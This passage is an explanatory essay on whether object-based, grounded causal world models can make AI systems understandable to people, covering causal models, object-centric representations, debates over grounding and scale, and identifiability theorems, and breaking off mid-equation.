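# Can grounded causal world models make machine intelligence understandable to people?

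## What a grounded causal world model is, and what it means to understand one

A world model is the part of an artificial intelligence system that predicts how its surroundings will change, including in response to its own actions. A robot that clears tables needs some form of world model to predict that a cup near the edge may fall. Most world models today are neural networks, which store what they learn as large collections of numbers that nobody has assigned a meaning. Some researchers would rather build world models from objects, their properties, and rules of cause and effect, and they expect people to find these models easier to follow, check and correct. Such a model is causal if its rules cover what happens when somebody changes part of the scene from outside. It is grounded if its terms are connected through perception and action to the things they stand for, and not only to other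 words.

Several of these words have more than one meaning, and people who disagree about whether machines can be understandable are sometimes answering different questions. A simple example is enough to clarify most of the meanings. Someone pushes a cup off a table, and it breaks.

### The cup as a causal model

A structural causal model describes an event with a set of variables and an equation for each variable that has causes inside the model. The equation gives the variable's value from the values of its direct causes. For the cup, five variables will do, each of them 1 for yes and 0 for no: *Push* (someone pushes the cup), *Rattle* (the saucer rattles), *Fall* (the cup goes over the edge), *Fragile* (the cup is china and not, say, steel) and *Break*. The equations are:

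- Rattle = Push
- Fall = Push
- Break = Fall × Fragile

*Push* and *Fragile* have no equation because their values come from outside the model. Gravity and the hard floor are background assumptions that do not appear in the model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Causal Models* (2018) similarly assumes oxygen is present in its introductory example of a gas grill.

An intervention sets a variable from outside, regardless of its usual causes. Holding the cup is an intervention on *Fall*. To represent it, we replace the equation Fall = Push with Fall = 0 and leave the other equations unchanged. The change can affect the effects of *Fall* but not its causes.

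| Situation | Push | Rattle | Fall | Fragile | Break |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone pushes the cup | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Nobody touches the cup | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Someone pushes the cup, someone else holds it | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Someone pushes the cup, someone else muffles the saucer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If nobody ever holds cups, a person who sees that the cup has not fallen can infer that there was no push and no rattle. A person who is holding the cup can't infer either, because the cup would stay on the table even if something pushed it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes Pr(Break | Fall = 0) for the probability of a breakage given that one sees no fall, and Pr(Break | do(Fall = 0)) for the probability given that one prevents the fall.

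In a house where nobody ever catches a cup, a china cup breaks every time the saucer rattles. The correlation is perfect, but muffling the saucer would not save any cups. A program that learned from recordings of that house could predict breakages from the sound alone, but it would be wrong the first time somebody caught a cup. *Causal Models* gives numbers for a similar case, in which a potassium deficiency makes a woman both eat bananas and suffer migraines. Her chance of a migraine is about 65 percent on days when she eats a banana and about 12 percent on other days. If she overrides the deficiency's influence and decides for herself whether to eat a banana, the chance is 26 percent either way.

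The same equations answer questions about what would have happened. The cup broke, so it must have been pushed and must have been fragile. If we keep those two values, replace the equation for *Fall* with Fall = 0, and recalculate, we find that the cup would have survived had someone held it. The answer is this definite only because the equations are complete. Suppose that 11 percent of people exposed to asbestos develop lung cancer, against 6 percent of people not exposed, and that an exposed man has the disease. The encyclopedia entry shows that the chance he would have stayed healthy without the asbestos could be anything from 45 to 100 percent, depending on how individuals differ. A system can therefore hold accurate statistics and still lack the information needed to explain why a particular event happened.

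### State, objects and grounding

The survey *World Models* (2026) found no universally accepted definition of a world model. It recommended separating models that forecast future states conditioned on actions from generators that produce realistic sensory data but may not allow interactive control. World Labs, a company that builds world models, sorts them by output in *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026): renderers produce pixels, simulators produce a description of the scene that other programs can compute with, and planners produce actions. In *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory objects that the same internal model could produce all three outputs, so classifying by output does not establish what the internal model is. Anyone who wants to read a world model needs to know that.

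What most of the definitions share is a loop. The world is in some state, an agent acts, the state changes, and the agent receives an observation that shows only part of it. A camera shows the front of the cup and gives its material away only indirectly. The agent therefore needs a stand-in for the state, which it infers from past observations and actions. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints*, writes the stand-in as *z* and the world model as

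p(z<sub>t+1</sub> | z<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t</sub>),

the probability of each possible next *z*, given the present one and the action *a*. Since no sensor measures *z* directly, it is a latent variable, a quantity the model infers and uses but does not observe. Kim also restates a standard result from causal inference that fits the house with the rattling saucer. Training a model only to predict observed events does not, without further assumptions or interventions, determine what would follow from actions that nobody took.

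How readable the model is depends on the form of *z*. It could be an explicit record, such as "cup, three centimetres from the edge, fragile", or a single vector of 512 unnamed numbers. Suppose that both predict breakages equally well. With the record, anyone can look up whether the robot is treating this cup as fragile, and can correct a mistake by changing one entry. The vector must also contain this information, because the predictions depend on it, but the information may be spread across many numbers, each of which may also encode parts of other facts. Nobody can say in advance which numbers to change to correct a mistake, or what else would change as a result. As Kim puts it, a state of this kind may still support prediction while being "difficult to intervene on, inspect, or search over".

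Object-centric representation lies between the record and the vector. It divides the scene into separate objects, each with its own properties. It replaces the single *z* with several, z<sup>1</sup> to z<sup>n</sup>, and the model predicts each object's next state from its present state, its neighbours and the action. Each object's part of the state is called a slot. *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) describes Slot Attention as a key mechanism in this line of work. In Slot Attention, a fixed number of slots compete for different parts of the image.

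Dividing a scene into slots gets a reader only part of the way to "cup, position, fragile", because the contents of a slot are usually unnamed numbers too, just fewer of them. It also doesn't make a model causal. Kim points out that representing a cup and a hand is different from representing what the hand would do to the cup. The example is also awkward for slots because the fall turns one object into thirty shards and perhaps a puddle of tea. Kim lists clutter, deformable objects and fluids among the things that such decompositions may handle badly.

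A representation can be explicit and readable without being grounded. If a programmer types "fragile: yes" into a database, anyone can read the entry, but nothing connects it to a cup. It becomes grounded when camera images and gripper readings produce it, and when it affects how hard the gripper squeezes. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026), a review that draws on philosophy, psychology and computer science, notes that some writers stretch the word "grounding" to cover links between one symbol and another. This report uses the stricter sense, which ties symbols to perception and action.

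### From Craik to deep learning

The idea is older than the field of artificial intelligence. In *The Nature of Explanation*, the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik (1943) proposed that thought works by running a "small-scale model" of reality, which lets a person design a bridge and know that it will bear a train before it is built. He required only that a model share the "relation-structure" of the thing it imitates. His example was Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that looks nothing like a tide but combines oscillations in the way a tide does. A model can meet this requirement and still be incomprehensible to a person who examines its workings.

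The early programs were still readable, because people wrote their contents by hand. The best known is SHRDLU, which Winograd built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and described in *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program* (1971). It had a vocabulary of about 200 words and took typed instructions and questions about toy blocks on a simulated table. Explicit statements recorded every block's size, shape, colour and location. In the sample dialogue, a user asks why it picked up a green pyramid and then keeps asking why, and each reply gives the next higher goal stored in the program. It moved the pyramid to get rid of it, which it did to clear a red cube, to put that cube on a green one, to build a stack, because the user had asked for a stack. When the user asks why it dropped a block that it never dropped, it finds no such event in its memory and gives no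 explanation. SHRDLU had objects, rules and a truthful account of its own reasons, but it had no grounding, because Winograd supplied the scene as data, on the assumption that some sort of robot eye would have provided it.

Hand-written models of this kind did not scale up to realistic settings, according to Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback*. By the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on them and declared that "the world is its own best model". His paper *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991) describes mobile robots that worked unsupervised in ordinary offices without a central model. They ran many simple processes in parallel, each connected directly to the world through perception and action. However, a later retrospective, also titled *Intelligence without Representation*, quotes a clarification in which Brooks allows "partial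 models of the world" but still rules out explicit representations of goals, which SHRDLU used to produce its answers.

Deep learning brought world models back in another form. Neural networks can build up an internal approximation of their training environment without anyone writing it down, which solves the problem of scale but gives up the readable vocabulary. Researchers disagree about how coherent these approximations are. In 2025 Quanta Magazine judged that large language models mostly learn "bags of heuristics", disconnected rules of thumb that need not be consistent with one another. World models also differ in purpose. The Shanghai team distinguishes models built for understanding, which should expose the entities and mechanisms in a scene, from models built for prediction, which can be less interpretable as long as their forecasts are good. The team thinks understanding should come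 first, but companies that sell video generation have little reason to prioritize it.

### Understanding by machines, and of machines

Chen and colleagues compare two imaginary systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a table of measurements and gets 83 percent of the test questions right. EQUATION computes d = ½gt², which ignores air friction, and gets 76 percent right. On an ability-based account, understanding is performance, so LOOK-UP understands more on this test. On a model-based account, understanding depends on what is inside the system, so EQUATION understands more because it represents how distance depends on time. The two accounts can agree when the test uses times that are not in the table, because LOOK-UP fails on those questions.

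Both accounts have a weakness, since a system can perform well by fitting the test too closely, or have internal structure that it doesn't use. People would hesitate to say that someone understood Newton's law of gravitation if they regularly misapplied it, even if a scan showed that the law was encoded somewhere in their brain. The review adds two further requirements that some people would impose, which are the right causal history with the thing understood and the relevant experience. It doesn't endorse any single account, but recommends specifying which system and subject a claim concerns, and whether a piece of evidence constitutes understanding or only points to it. For example, a researcher's ability to decode "fragile" from a robot's internal activity is relevant to the model-based claim, while a year without breakages is relevant to the ability-based one.

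The framework also applies in the other direction, when a person understands a machine. The person might have a correct mental picture of how the machine works, or be able to say what it would have done in different circumstances. For example, if a kitchen robot refuses to put a cup on a high shelf, the person might be able to say whether it would have used a lower one. Researchers call a system "interpretable" when they mean either kind of understanding, and in practice they want at least five different things from such a system.

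- Predicting the system means saying what it will do with the next cup.
- Explaining a decision means saying why it refused this time.
- Finding errors means noticing, before anything goes wrong, that it has classed a steel cup as fragile.
- Correcting the system means changing that classification and getting the intended change in behaviour, with no others.
- Learning from the system means finding out something about cups that people did not know, as researchers have tried to do with chess by extracting the "hidden knowledge" of the game-playing program AlphaZero.

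Success at one of these is weak evidence of success at another. A cook who has worked beside the robot for a month may predict its behavior very well with no idea of what goes on inside it. A printout of ten thousand equations may contain the full explanation of every decision and still be useless for finding the equation that is wrong. Correction depends most on the machine's structure, because it is an intervention on the machine instead of the cup, and changing one value has to leave all the other equations as they were. Learning conflicts with the rest, because a machine whose concepts matched people's exactly would be easy to follow but could not teach anyone a new one.

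There are also two ways to pursue any of these goals. One is to make a system readable by design, so that the parts people read are the parts that produce its behavior. SHRDLU's answers, for example, came from records of the goals that had directed its actions. The other is to train a system without regard to readability and explain it afterwards, for instance with a probe, a small predictor that researchers train to read a given fact from a network's internal activity. A readable design can mislead if a designer labels a variable "fragile" but the variable tracks something else after training. An explanation produced afterwards can be plausible but unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't report what actually produced the decision. Chen and colleagues caution that evidence from decoding techniques is often indirect and that the techniques can be unreliable.

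### Four meanings of "shared terms"

Object-based causal models are meant to let people and machines reason in shared terms. "Shared" could mean four things here, and the word "fragile", for example, can be shared in some of these senses but not others.

Sharing a format is the least demanding. The machine's state has an entry named "fragile", which a person can read. But a programmer could rename the entry "blue" throughout the code without changing any predictions, so the name doesn't guarantee that the entry tracks fragility.

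Sharing reference means picking out the same things, which is possible without a common word. Chen and colleagues discuss an image classifier that assigns a photograph to "class 949". The label means nothing to a human reader, but the people who labelled the training photographs were labelling strawberries, and on one view that history makes the class about strawberries. Grounding concerns what a label is connected to, which a reader can't learn from the label alone.

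Two parties can agree about every case so far and still have different concepts. Suppose the robot judges whether a cup is fragile by the thickness of its walls, and the cook judges by its material. If all the cups in the kitchen are thin china or thick steel, they never disagree. But when someone buys a thin steel cup, the robot treats it as fragile and the cook calls it sturdy. Only unfamiliar cases can reveal a difference like this, so agreement on familiar ones is little evidence that the two share a concept.

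Sharing inferences means drawing the same conclusions from the same term. A person who hears "this cup is fragile" concludes that it will break if dropped, that it needs wrapping before a house move, and that its shards will be sharp. In the five-variable model, *Fragile* appears in a single equation, and it implies only that the cup will break if it falls. Philosophers who follow Ludwig Wittgenstein in identifying the meaning of a word with its use would say that the model has at best a small part of the human concept. That part may be enough for a robot that only carries cups from table to sink. Problems arise when a person reads "fragile" on the screen, assumes that the model includes the rest of the concept, and asks the robot to pack for a move.

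## The argument that objects and causal rules make machines understandable

Noumenal Labs, an AI company, wants to build machines that think in the same terms as people, so that each can understand the other. Ramstead, Pattisapu and colleagues (2025), in *Noumenal Labs White Paper*, explain why the company expects objects and causal rules to achieve this. The paper's subtitle is *How To Build A Brain*, and its argument has roughly five steps:

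1. Anything that persists in an environment comes to model that environment, and the structure of the model mirrors the structure of the environment.
2. People evolved among rocks, water, animals and other things big enough to see and handle. Simple physical models of such objects are therefore the elements of human thought, and people recombine them to think about everything else.
3. Two intelligences can understand each other only if they represent the world in a common format.
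4. Language can't serve as that format, because it describes both the world and human thought badly.
5. A machine that people can understand should therefore consist of simple object models that combine freely, and not of artificial neurons.

The first premise comes from the free energy principle, the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory of self-organization. To survive, a cell must respond differently to food and to poison, so its internal state must carry information about which one is present. Larger animals must keep track of larger things. Ramstead and colleagues argue that if evolution fitted human thought to the everyday world, and science supplies the best models of that world, then the structure of scientific models is a good guide to the structure of human thought.

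The fourth premise is a criticism of current AI systems, which the paper calls "word models" because they map images, sounds and measurements onto words. According to the paper, most species get by without language, and people's own accounts of why they did something are among the least reliable data in psychology. Physics made progress only after it acquired a mathematical language more precise than ordinary speech.

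To support the second premise, the paper points to infants' early grasp of how physical objects behave, the mammalian brain's reuse of old regions for new tasks, and people's habit of explaining difficult things by physical analogy, as when a teacher compares curved space-time to a rubber mat under a heavy ball. To support the conclusion, it names applications in video game objects, virtual training grounds for robots, and the analysis of financial markets. The paper reports no experiment, so whether people can better predict, explain or correct a machine of this design than a neural network is untested, and the argument rests on its premises.

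### Blankets, sparse interactions and forces

Ramstead and colleagues want to model a basketball as it matters to someone playing with it, as a thing that bounces in a certain way and that a hand can hold or throw, rather than as a collection of polymer chains. They use a general method from statistics to find this level of description.

The Markov blanket of an object is the set of variables that statistically separates the object from its surroundings. If *b* is the blanket, *i* the inside and *e* everything outside, then

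p(i, e | b) = p(i | b) × p(e | b).

Once you know the state of the blanket, learning more about the inside tells you nothing new about the outside. The paper's example is a gas. A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> molecules, but its temperature, pressure and density are enough to predict its effects on its surroundings, such as how hard it pushes on a piston. The positions of individual molecules add nothing to the prediction, so it makes sense to treat the gas as a single object. The paper also defines types of object by their effects. Two things belong to the same type if they interact with their surroundings in the same way, whatever is inside them.

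This definition has a practical weakness. A china cup with a hairline crack inside its wall behaves like an intact cup when somebody fills, carries or washes it. A system that sorts objects by the interactions it has observed will put both cups in the same class until one breaks.

Interactions are sparse when each object affects only a few others at a time. Twenty objects on a table form 190 pairs, but most of those pairs don't interact at any given moment. The proposed model keeps a list of which objects are interacting and updates it as things move. When the cup falls off the table, the model removes its interaction with the table and soon adds one with the floor. An explanation of why the cup broke can then mention only two or three things. This is probably the feature of the proposal that would help a human reader most.

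The last ingredient is a common language for interactions. Suppose a system knows 100 types of object and has a separate rule for every possible pairing, including pairs of the same type. It needs 5,050 rules, and it has none for two things it has never seen together. Physics avoids this problem by describing interactions as forces. Each type then needs only one description, of the forces it exerts and how it responds to forces, so 100 descriptions cover all the pairs. A robot could predict what happens when a melon lands on a trampoline without having seen it. For fluids and electrical systems, the common language is fluxes. For more complicated objects, the proposal is to treat a "force" as a transfer of information across a boundary.

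### Other routes to the same view

Cognitive scientists came to a similar design by studying how people learn. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), Brenden Lake and colleagues proposed that machines should build causal models and start with something like a young child's intuitive physics and psychology. They were mainly concerned that neural networks need far more examples than people do to learn new concepts.

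Collins, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Building Machines that Learn and Think with People*, applied these ideas to collaboration. They want machines to be "thought partners" and set three conditions: the machine understands the person, the person understands the machine, and the two share an accurate representation of what they are working on. They would engineer these properties instead of hoping that they emerge from training on human text. Their models would represent more than physical objects. For example, a machine that helps a doctor would need to represent the biology of the disease as well as the doctor's goals, lack of time, and beliefs, which may be false. They suggest writing such models as probabilistic programs, which contain uncertain quantities and revise them as evidence comes in, and would also allow language models as components.

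Lange and Kording (2025) make a third argument in *Causality in the human niche*. They argue that the everyday world is simple when described with the right variables, because most events then have one cause or a few. For example, when a vase falls and shatters, a physically accurate account involves kinetic energy, local stress, and cracks spreading through countless molecules, but a person says that the cat knocked it off the shelf. Lange and Kording expect machines that do human tasks in human surroundings to benefit from human habits of causal thinking, and they say this could make the machines more interpretable.

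However, Lange and Kording think that structural causal models leave out much of what people do. Someone who knows how cups behave will apply that knowledge to bowls because the two are similar. The five-variable model of the cup offers no natural way to do this, since its equations don't represent what a bowl has in common with a cup. Lange and Kording also regard a causal model as a tool that depends on its user's goals and perspective, not as a picture of how the world really is. Ramstead and colleagues need a closer match between thought and world than this view provides.

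The most ambitious version of this argument comes from AI safety. Ruthenis (2025), in *Research Agenda*, proposes a "standalone" world model, with no agent attached, that people could consult for scientific knowledge too advanced for them to discover themselves. Reading it should be like learning a vast code base and new physics from a textbook at the same time, which is hard but which people do manage. Ruthenis notes that people can hold only a few things in mind at once, yet they understand economies and living bodies by breaking them into parts that are simple given what they already know. The world must therefore allow such descriptions.

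To find one, Ruthenis would compress a large and varied dataset into the shortest possible program in a language that people can read, such as Python. A pattern that occurs in many places would then appear in the program only once, as a higher-level concept. Insisting on Python costs little, because of a standard result about program length. If K<sub>A</sub>(x) is the length of the shortest program that produces the data *x* in language A, then for any two general-purpose languages

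K<sub>A</sub>(x) ≤ K<sub>B</sub>(x) + c,

where *c* is the length of an interpreter for B written in A and does not depend on *x*. A Python program could still consist of a few readable lines wrapped around an enormous neural network. Ruthenis replies that every one of the network's parameters would count towards the program's length, so a program built from neat abstractions would be shorter, provided that the world has neat abstractions to find.

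The result limits the program's length, but the program could still be hard to find or read. Very short programs are often cryptic, a problem Ruthenis acknowledges and hopes to fix by practical tinkering. One commenter on the proposal objected that it needs a revolution in program induction, the automatic writing of programs from data. Another argued that there are endlessly many things to learn about the world, so a system needs goals to determine what to study. Ruthenis answered that people could choose the data. According to the proposal, one of its three technical problems looks tractable, the second lacks a formal statement, and work on the third has hardly begun.

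### Survival does not fix a format

The first premise is that a surviving system must carry certain information, but that information need not be in a form people can read. A bacterium satisfies the premise, yet whatever model of its surroundings it has consists of concentrations of molecules, and biologists need careful experiments to find out what any of them track. Craik's comparison with a tide predictor made of pulleys suggests that the form can be almost anything. A system may not need much of a model, either. Lange and Kording point out that many organisms thrive with a limited ability to form one, and that "model-free" learning programs learn useful behavior by trial and error without any explicit model. Brooks's office robots also worked without much of a model.

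A defender of the argument can reply that it only has to be true of people. Humans are generalists who constantly face new situations and plan for them, and Lange and Kording agree that an internal model helps with that. They also list features of human surroundings that favor particular kinds of models: things come in types, small parts form larger wholes, most interactions involve few participants, and people designed much of the environment to suit themselves. This reply is convincing, but it supports a weaker premise, that an agent doing human tasks in a human kitchen would do well to keep track of cups and what happens to them. The agent could do so with slots, a program, or patterns spread across a neural network.

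*Language Models Understand Us, Poorly* (Moore, 2022) offers the best defense of the third premise, that mutual understanding needs a common format. It separates understanding as reliability, where one party can count on the other to respond in a certain way, from understanding as representation, where a message produces an internal state similar enough to the one intended. People understand each other without inspecting each other's brains, which seems to count against the premise. But two friends who text about being unhappy can rely on behavior alone because each can safely assume that the other's mind works in much the same way. Nobody can assume that about a machine. Moore argues that unless people can examine its representations, it will make mistakes of kinds they don't know about.

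Moore says explicitly that this doesn't require choosing particular representations in advance. Their content must be similar, but their formats can differ, as a street map and a list of directions can both get a visitor to the station. Ramstead and colleagues also call the common format a "prerequisite" of mutual understanding, but it may not be enough. A model of a whole city, with millions of objects exerting familiar forces on one another, would be in the right format but too big for anyone to follow.

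The Markov blanket causes a further difficulty. According to the white paper, a model of an object's boundary is as good as a model of the whole object, whatever happens inside. If that applied to a robot, anyone who could predict its behavior would already understand it as fully as possible, and there would be no reason to make its insides readable. The reason has to come from elsewhere, most obviously from the need to correct the robot. A person who wants to repair its mistaken belief about a cup needs to know where the robot stores that belief.

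### A label is not a meaning

Suppose someone builds the robot out of object models, and its screen displays "cup: fragile". The computer scientist Drew McDermott (1976) warned about this kind of label in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, where he criticized researchers who gave parts of their programs names such as UNDERSTAND or GOAL. He wrote that a researcher who does this is "merely begging the question", in a passage that Mitchell (2021) quotes in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*. McDermott proposed renaming the part G0034 and seeing whether anybody could still be persuaded that it implemented some part of understanding.

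Mitchell finds the same habit in the names of tests. After programs outscored people on benchmarks named after question answering and language understanding, journalists wrote headlines saying that computers were becoming better readers than humans, although the tests measured only narrow versions of those skills. Bad names also mislead careful readers. When participants in *Generative Explanations for Program Synthesizers* (2024) studied code with unsuitable function names, they worked out what the functions were for in only one of the programs.

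We can apply McDermott's test to the white paper's own vocabulary. In a model of colliding billiard balls, one could rename "force" to G0034 and lose very little. The quantity would still have a direction, add up with others like it, and change the balls' speeds according to their masses, so a physicist would soon recognize it. The paper also proposes to model financial markets, where causes include analysts' opinions as well as the prices of other assets. The "force" that an opinion exerts on a share price would be some learned transfer of information, and no reader would guess that it was a force if it were called G0034.

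One possible reply is that the machine would find types of object in the data, by how things behave at their boundaries, so a type's connection to the world would not depend on a name a programmer had typed. That answers part of the objection, but a person has to read the result eventually, and somebody will have to decide that type 17 means "fragile". The design would let a reader check that decision by looking up what type 17 interacts with and what happens to it when it falls, because these facts stay the same under any name.

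### Language as the common ground

The white paper presents its proposal as a solution to the grounding problem, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asked how symbols inside a machine could mean something to the machine, and not only to the people who interpret them. Harnad compared the machine's situation to learning Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more Chinese. The paper's proposed solution was to connect the names of basic categories to sensory representations, which are images of things and the features that distinguish one category from another. Those names could then serve as the basis for other symbols.

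Harnad's question is how a symbol gets a meaning. Ramstead and colleagues also want to know how a person and a machine can come to mean the same thing, and they use "grounding" for both. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, separate five uses of the word:

- Referential grounding links a representation to the thing in the world that it stands for.
- Sensorimotor grounding links it to sensory or motor representations.
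- Relational grounding links it to other words.
- Communicative grounding is the mutual adjustment by which speakers establish common ground.
- Epistemic grounding links it to a store of knowledge.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding bears on Harnad's problem. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees but thinks they have not solved the problem. For mutual understanding, though, communicative grounding is at least as important, and people achieve it mostly by talking. This is a difficulty for the fourth premise, because people and language models already share language, which people have long used to understand one another.

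Researchers still dispute whether a language model's words refer to anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that they can, even if the model has only ever seen text. In the published version of their paper, they require that a representation have the right causal and informational relation to the world, and that a history of selection have given it the function of carrying that information. Human writers supply the relation to the world, because they wrote about cups after handling cups, and training can supply the history of selection. On their account, a camera or a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model's words to refer.

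*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) concludes instead that language models get around the grounding problem without solving it. It argues that they borrow the meanings people have already given to words, and can only lose some of that meaning when they make things up. Harnad (2024), in *Language Writ Large*, also says that ChatGPT lacks direct grounding, but he is surprised by how well it does and suspects that regularities in language itself are helping. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence from inside the models. It traced how they use information about their surroundings to predict words, and found that this happens mostly in the middle layers, although nobody had trained the models to do it.

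Someone who only wants to understand a machine may not need philosophers to agree. If the model and the cook call the same cups "fragile", including unfamiliar ones, it matters little to the cook whether the model connects the word to cups through a camera or through a million books. The phrase "word models" is also becoming less accurate. In a later blog post, also called *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière observe that language models increasingly handle data other than text and work inside systems that use tools.

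Ramstead and colleagues' remark about self-reports is a better reply. If people often invent explanations of their own behavior after the fact, a language model's written reasoning might be invented too, and a shared language would then give people a fluent story without showing them what produced the decision. This is a good reason not to rely on words alone. But it also weakens Ruthenis's argument that a readable world model must be possible because every human mind can read its own. If people are as bad at reporting their own thinking as the white paper says, the human example is not enough to prove this.

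### Learning at scale

The computer scientist Rich Sutton is the best-known critic of building human ideas into machines. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) looked back over 70 years of research and concluded that general methods that exploit ever cheaper computation are the most effective in the end, "and by a large margin". Early computer vision programs searched for edges or for shapes like cylinders, but Sutton notes that modern networks work without these built-in ideas and perform much better. Sutton advises researchers to stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects, multiple agents or symmetries, and to build in only methods that can discover such things.

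This has held up well as a claim about performance. In 2022 Moore doubted that scaling could go much further, partly because near-perfect scores on a range of English-language tasks seemed to require a training run costing about a billion dollars, which looked infeasible. AI companies now spend far more than that on computing.

One answer is that Sutton was writing about performance, while the argument for object models is about understanding. A hospital might reasonably prefer a somewhat less capable system that its staff can check, but it would not accept a much less capable one, so this answer depends on how large the difference in capability is. Systems that learn from explicit object models exist, such as AXIOM, which learns to play simple video games.

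The white paper's proposal also arguably builds in less than it seems to. It assumes that objects exist, have boundaries and interact sparsely, but it leaves the machine to find out which objects there are. The modern vision networks Sutton cites also make assumptions, since they build in convolution, which treats a pattern the same way wherever it appears in an image. The disagreement is then about how much to assume, although Sutton would still say that assuming objects is too much.

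Lange and Kording argue that for causal questions "scale is not enough". More recordings from the house with the rattling saucer would never show that muffling the saucer doesn't save any cups. Finding that out takes either an experiment or expert knowledge. This is correct, but the limit applies to passive observation rather than to neural networks. A large network can run experiments if it has the tools, and its training text includes reports of people's experiments.

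Ruthenis tries to accept Sutton's lesson while keeping the readable model. In Ruthenis's view, earlier symbolic systems failed because finding the right symbolic structure is a very hard search problem. A learning process can therefore use whatever methods work, as long as its final output is symbolic. This is still only a plan, but if it worked, people would no longer have to choose between learning at scale and a model they can read.

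### Debts and promises

Ann hands Ben a twenty-pound note. He owes her money if it is a loan but not if it is a gift. The note, the hands and the forces between them are the same in both cases, and only the agreement between Ann and Ben differs. A debt has no position or mass, and Ann can cancel it by saying so. Promises, deadlines and ownership are similar, and much of what people would want a household robot or a financial program to explain involves them.

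The white paper's answer would be that people understand abstract things by analogy with physical ones. English speakers talk about carrying a heavy debt, and the comparison is partly right, because a bigger debt is harder to bear and a second one adds to the first. But weights don't grow by 5 percent a year, and Ann could sell the debt to a stranger abroad without changing Ben's burden. Anyone who reasons correctly about debts has learned rules that don't come from weights.

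A machine could instead treat the debt as a latent variable that improves its predictions, since Ben is more likely to give Ann twenty pounds on Friday if he owes it. This captures part of the concept but misses that Ben ought to pay, which remains true even when everybody is certain he won't. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* cites the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that commitment and accountability are part of what gives language its meaning. On that view, the same omission affects many words besides "debt".

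Collins and colleagues are better placed to handle this because their models include people's beliefs and goals. Such a model could record that Ann expects repayment and that Ben knows it. However, adding beliefs and agreements means giving up the idea that physical objects are the only elements of human thought. Forces may also no longer serve as a common language. A machine can use them to predict how a melon and a trampoline will interact even if it has never seen them together, but not to work out whether Ben still has to pay on Friday if a flood has closed the bank.

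## What mathematics says about recovering objects and causes from data

Ramstead and colleagues leave the machine to discover which objects exist and what properties they have. Whether it can do so is a question of identifiability, that is, whether the available data are enough to recover the true latent variables, and up to what ambiguity. The main difficulty is that a model can reproduce its data perfectly and still represent the world using properties that no person would recognize.

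### Two descriptions of the same pictures

A camera takes pictures of a cup on a table. Only the cup's horizontal position, z<sub>1</sub>, and its redness, z<sub>2</sub>, vary from picture to picture. Each follows a standard Gaussian distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and the two are independent. An unknown process g turns the two numbers into a picture, x = g(z<sub>1</sub>, z<sub>2</sub>), and a learner sees only the pictures.

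Now define two other quantities:

u = (z<sub>1</sub> + z<sub>2</sub>)/√2 and v = (z<sub>1</sub> − z<sub>2</sub>)/√2.

On a chart with position on one axis and redness on the other, u and v are the old axes turned by 45 degrees, with one flipped. Each has mean 0 and variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, which makes them independent because they are jointly Gaussian. So u and v have exactly the same statistics as position and redness.

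The change of axes loses no information, because z<sub>1</sub> = (u + v)/√2 and z<sub>2</sub> = (u − v)/√2. A rival model can therefore draw u and v at random, convert them back, and apply g. It generates every picture as often as the original model does, so no test on the pictures can tell the two models apart.

| Cup | Position z<sub>1</sub> | Redness z<sub>2</sub> | u | v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
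| On the right, red | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| On the left, equally red | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1.41 |
| On the right, less red | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1.41 |

Moving the cup from right to left without repainting it changes both u and v. Conversely, correcting only u in the rival model changes both the cup's position and its color. If someone edits u from 1.41 to 0 for the first cup in the table, the cup moves to the middle and loses some of its red. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) describes a household robot that has to slide a cup to the left while a knife stays where it is. If one of the robot's latent variables mixes the two positions, a correction meant for the cup can also shift the knife.

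### Why more pictures don't help

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that this problem arises for any two or more independent latent variables that have a probability density, not only for Gaussian ones. There are infinitely many alternative sets of variables with the same distribution in which every new variable depends on every old one. One such set can be constructed by stretching each variable until it is Gaussian, rotating the result so that every variable mixes with every other, and then undoing the stretching.

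The theorem assumes that the learner sees only unlabelled observations and that nothing restricts the model or the process that produced the data. Under those conditions, more data cannot help, because both descriptions predict the same data. *From Generalist to Specialist Representation* (2026) makes the more general point that without identifiability, even infinite data and computation can't guarantee that a representation matches the truth.

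Locatello and colleagues left open the possibility that the task is feasible in practice, because real scenes have structure that a model with suitable built-in assumptions might exploit. They trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of images, using six methods of the time. The random starting point and the training settings mattered more than the choice of method. They found no reliable way to identify the models that had separated the variables well without using the true labels. All six methods were variational autoencoders, so the experiments are weaker evidence about today's methods than the theorem is.

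The same rotation limits a much newer method. LeJEPA learns from pairs of related pictures, such as successive frames of a video. It trains a network to give both pictures similar representations, while keeping the representations as a whole Gaussian so that they can't all collapse to one value. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, studied a world of independent Gaussian variables that change from one frame to the next by

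z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η,

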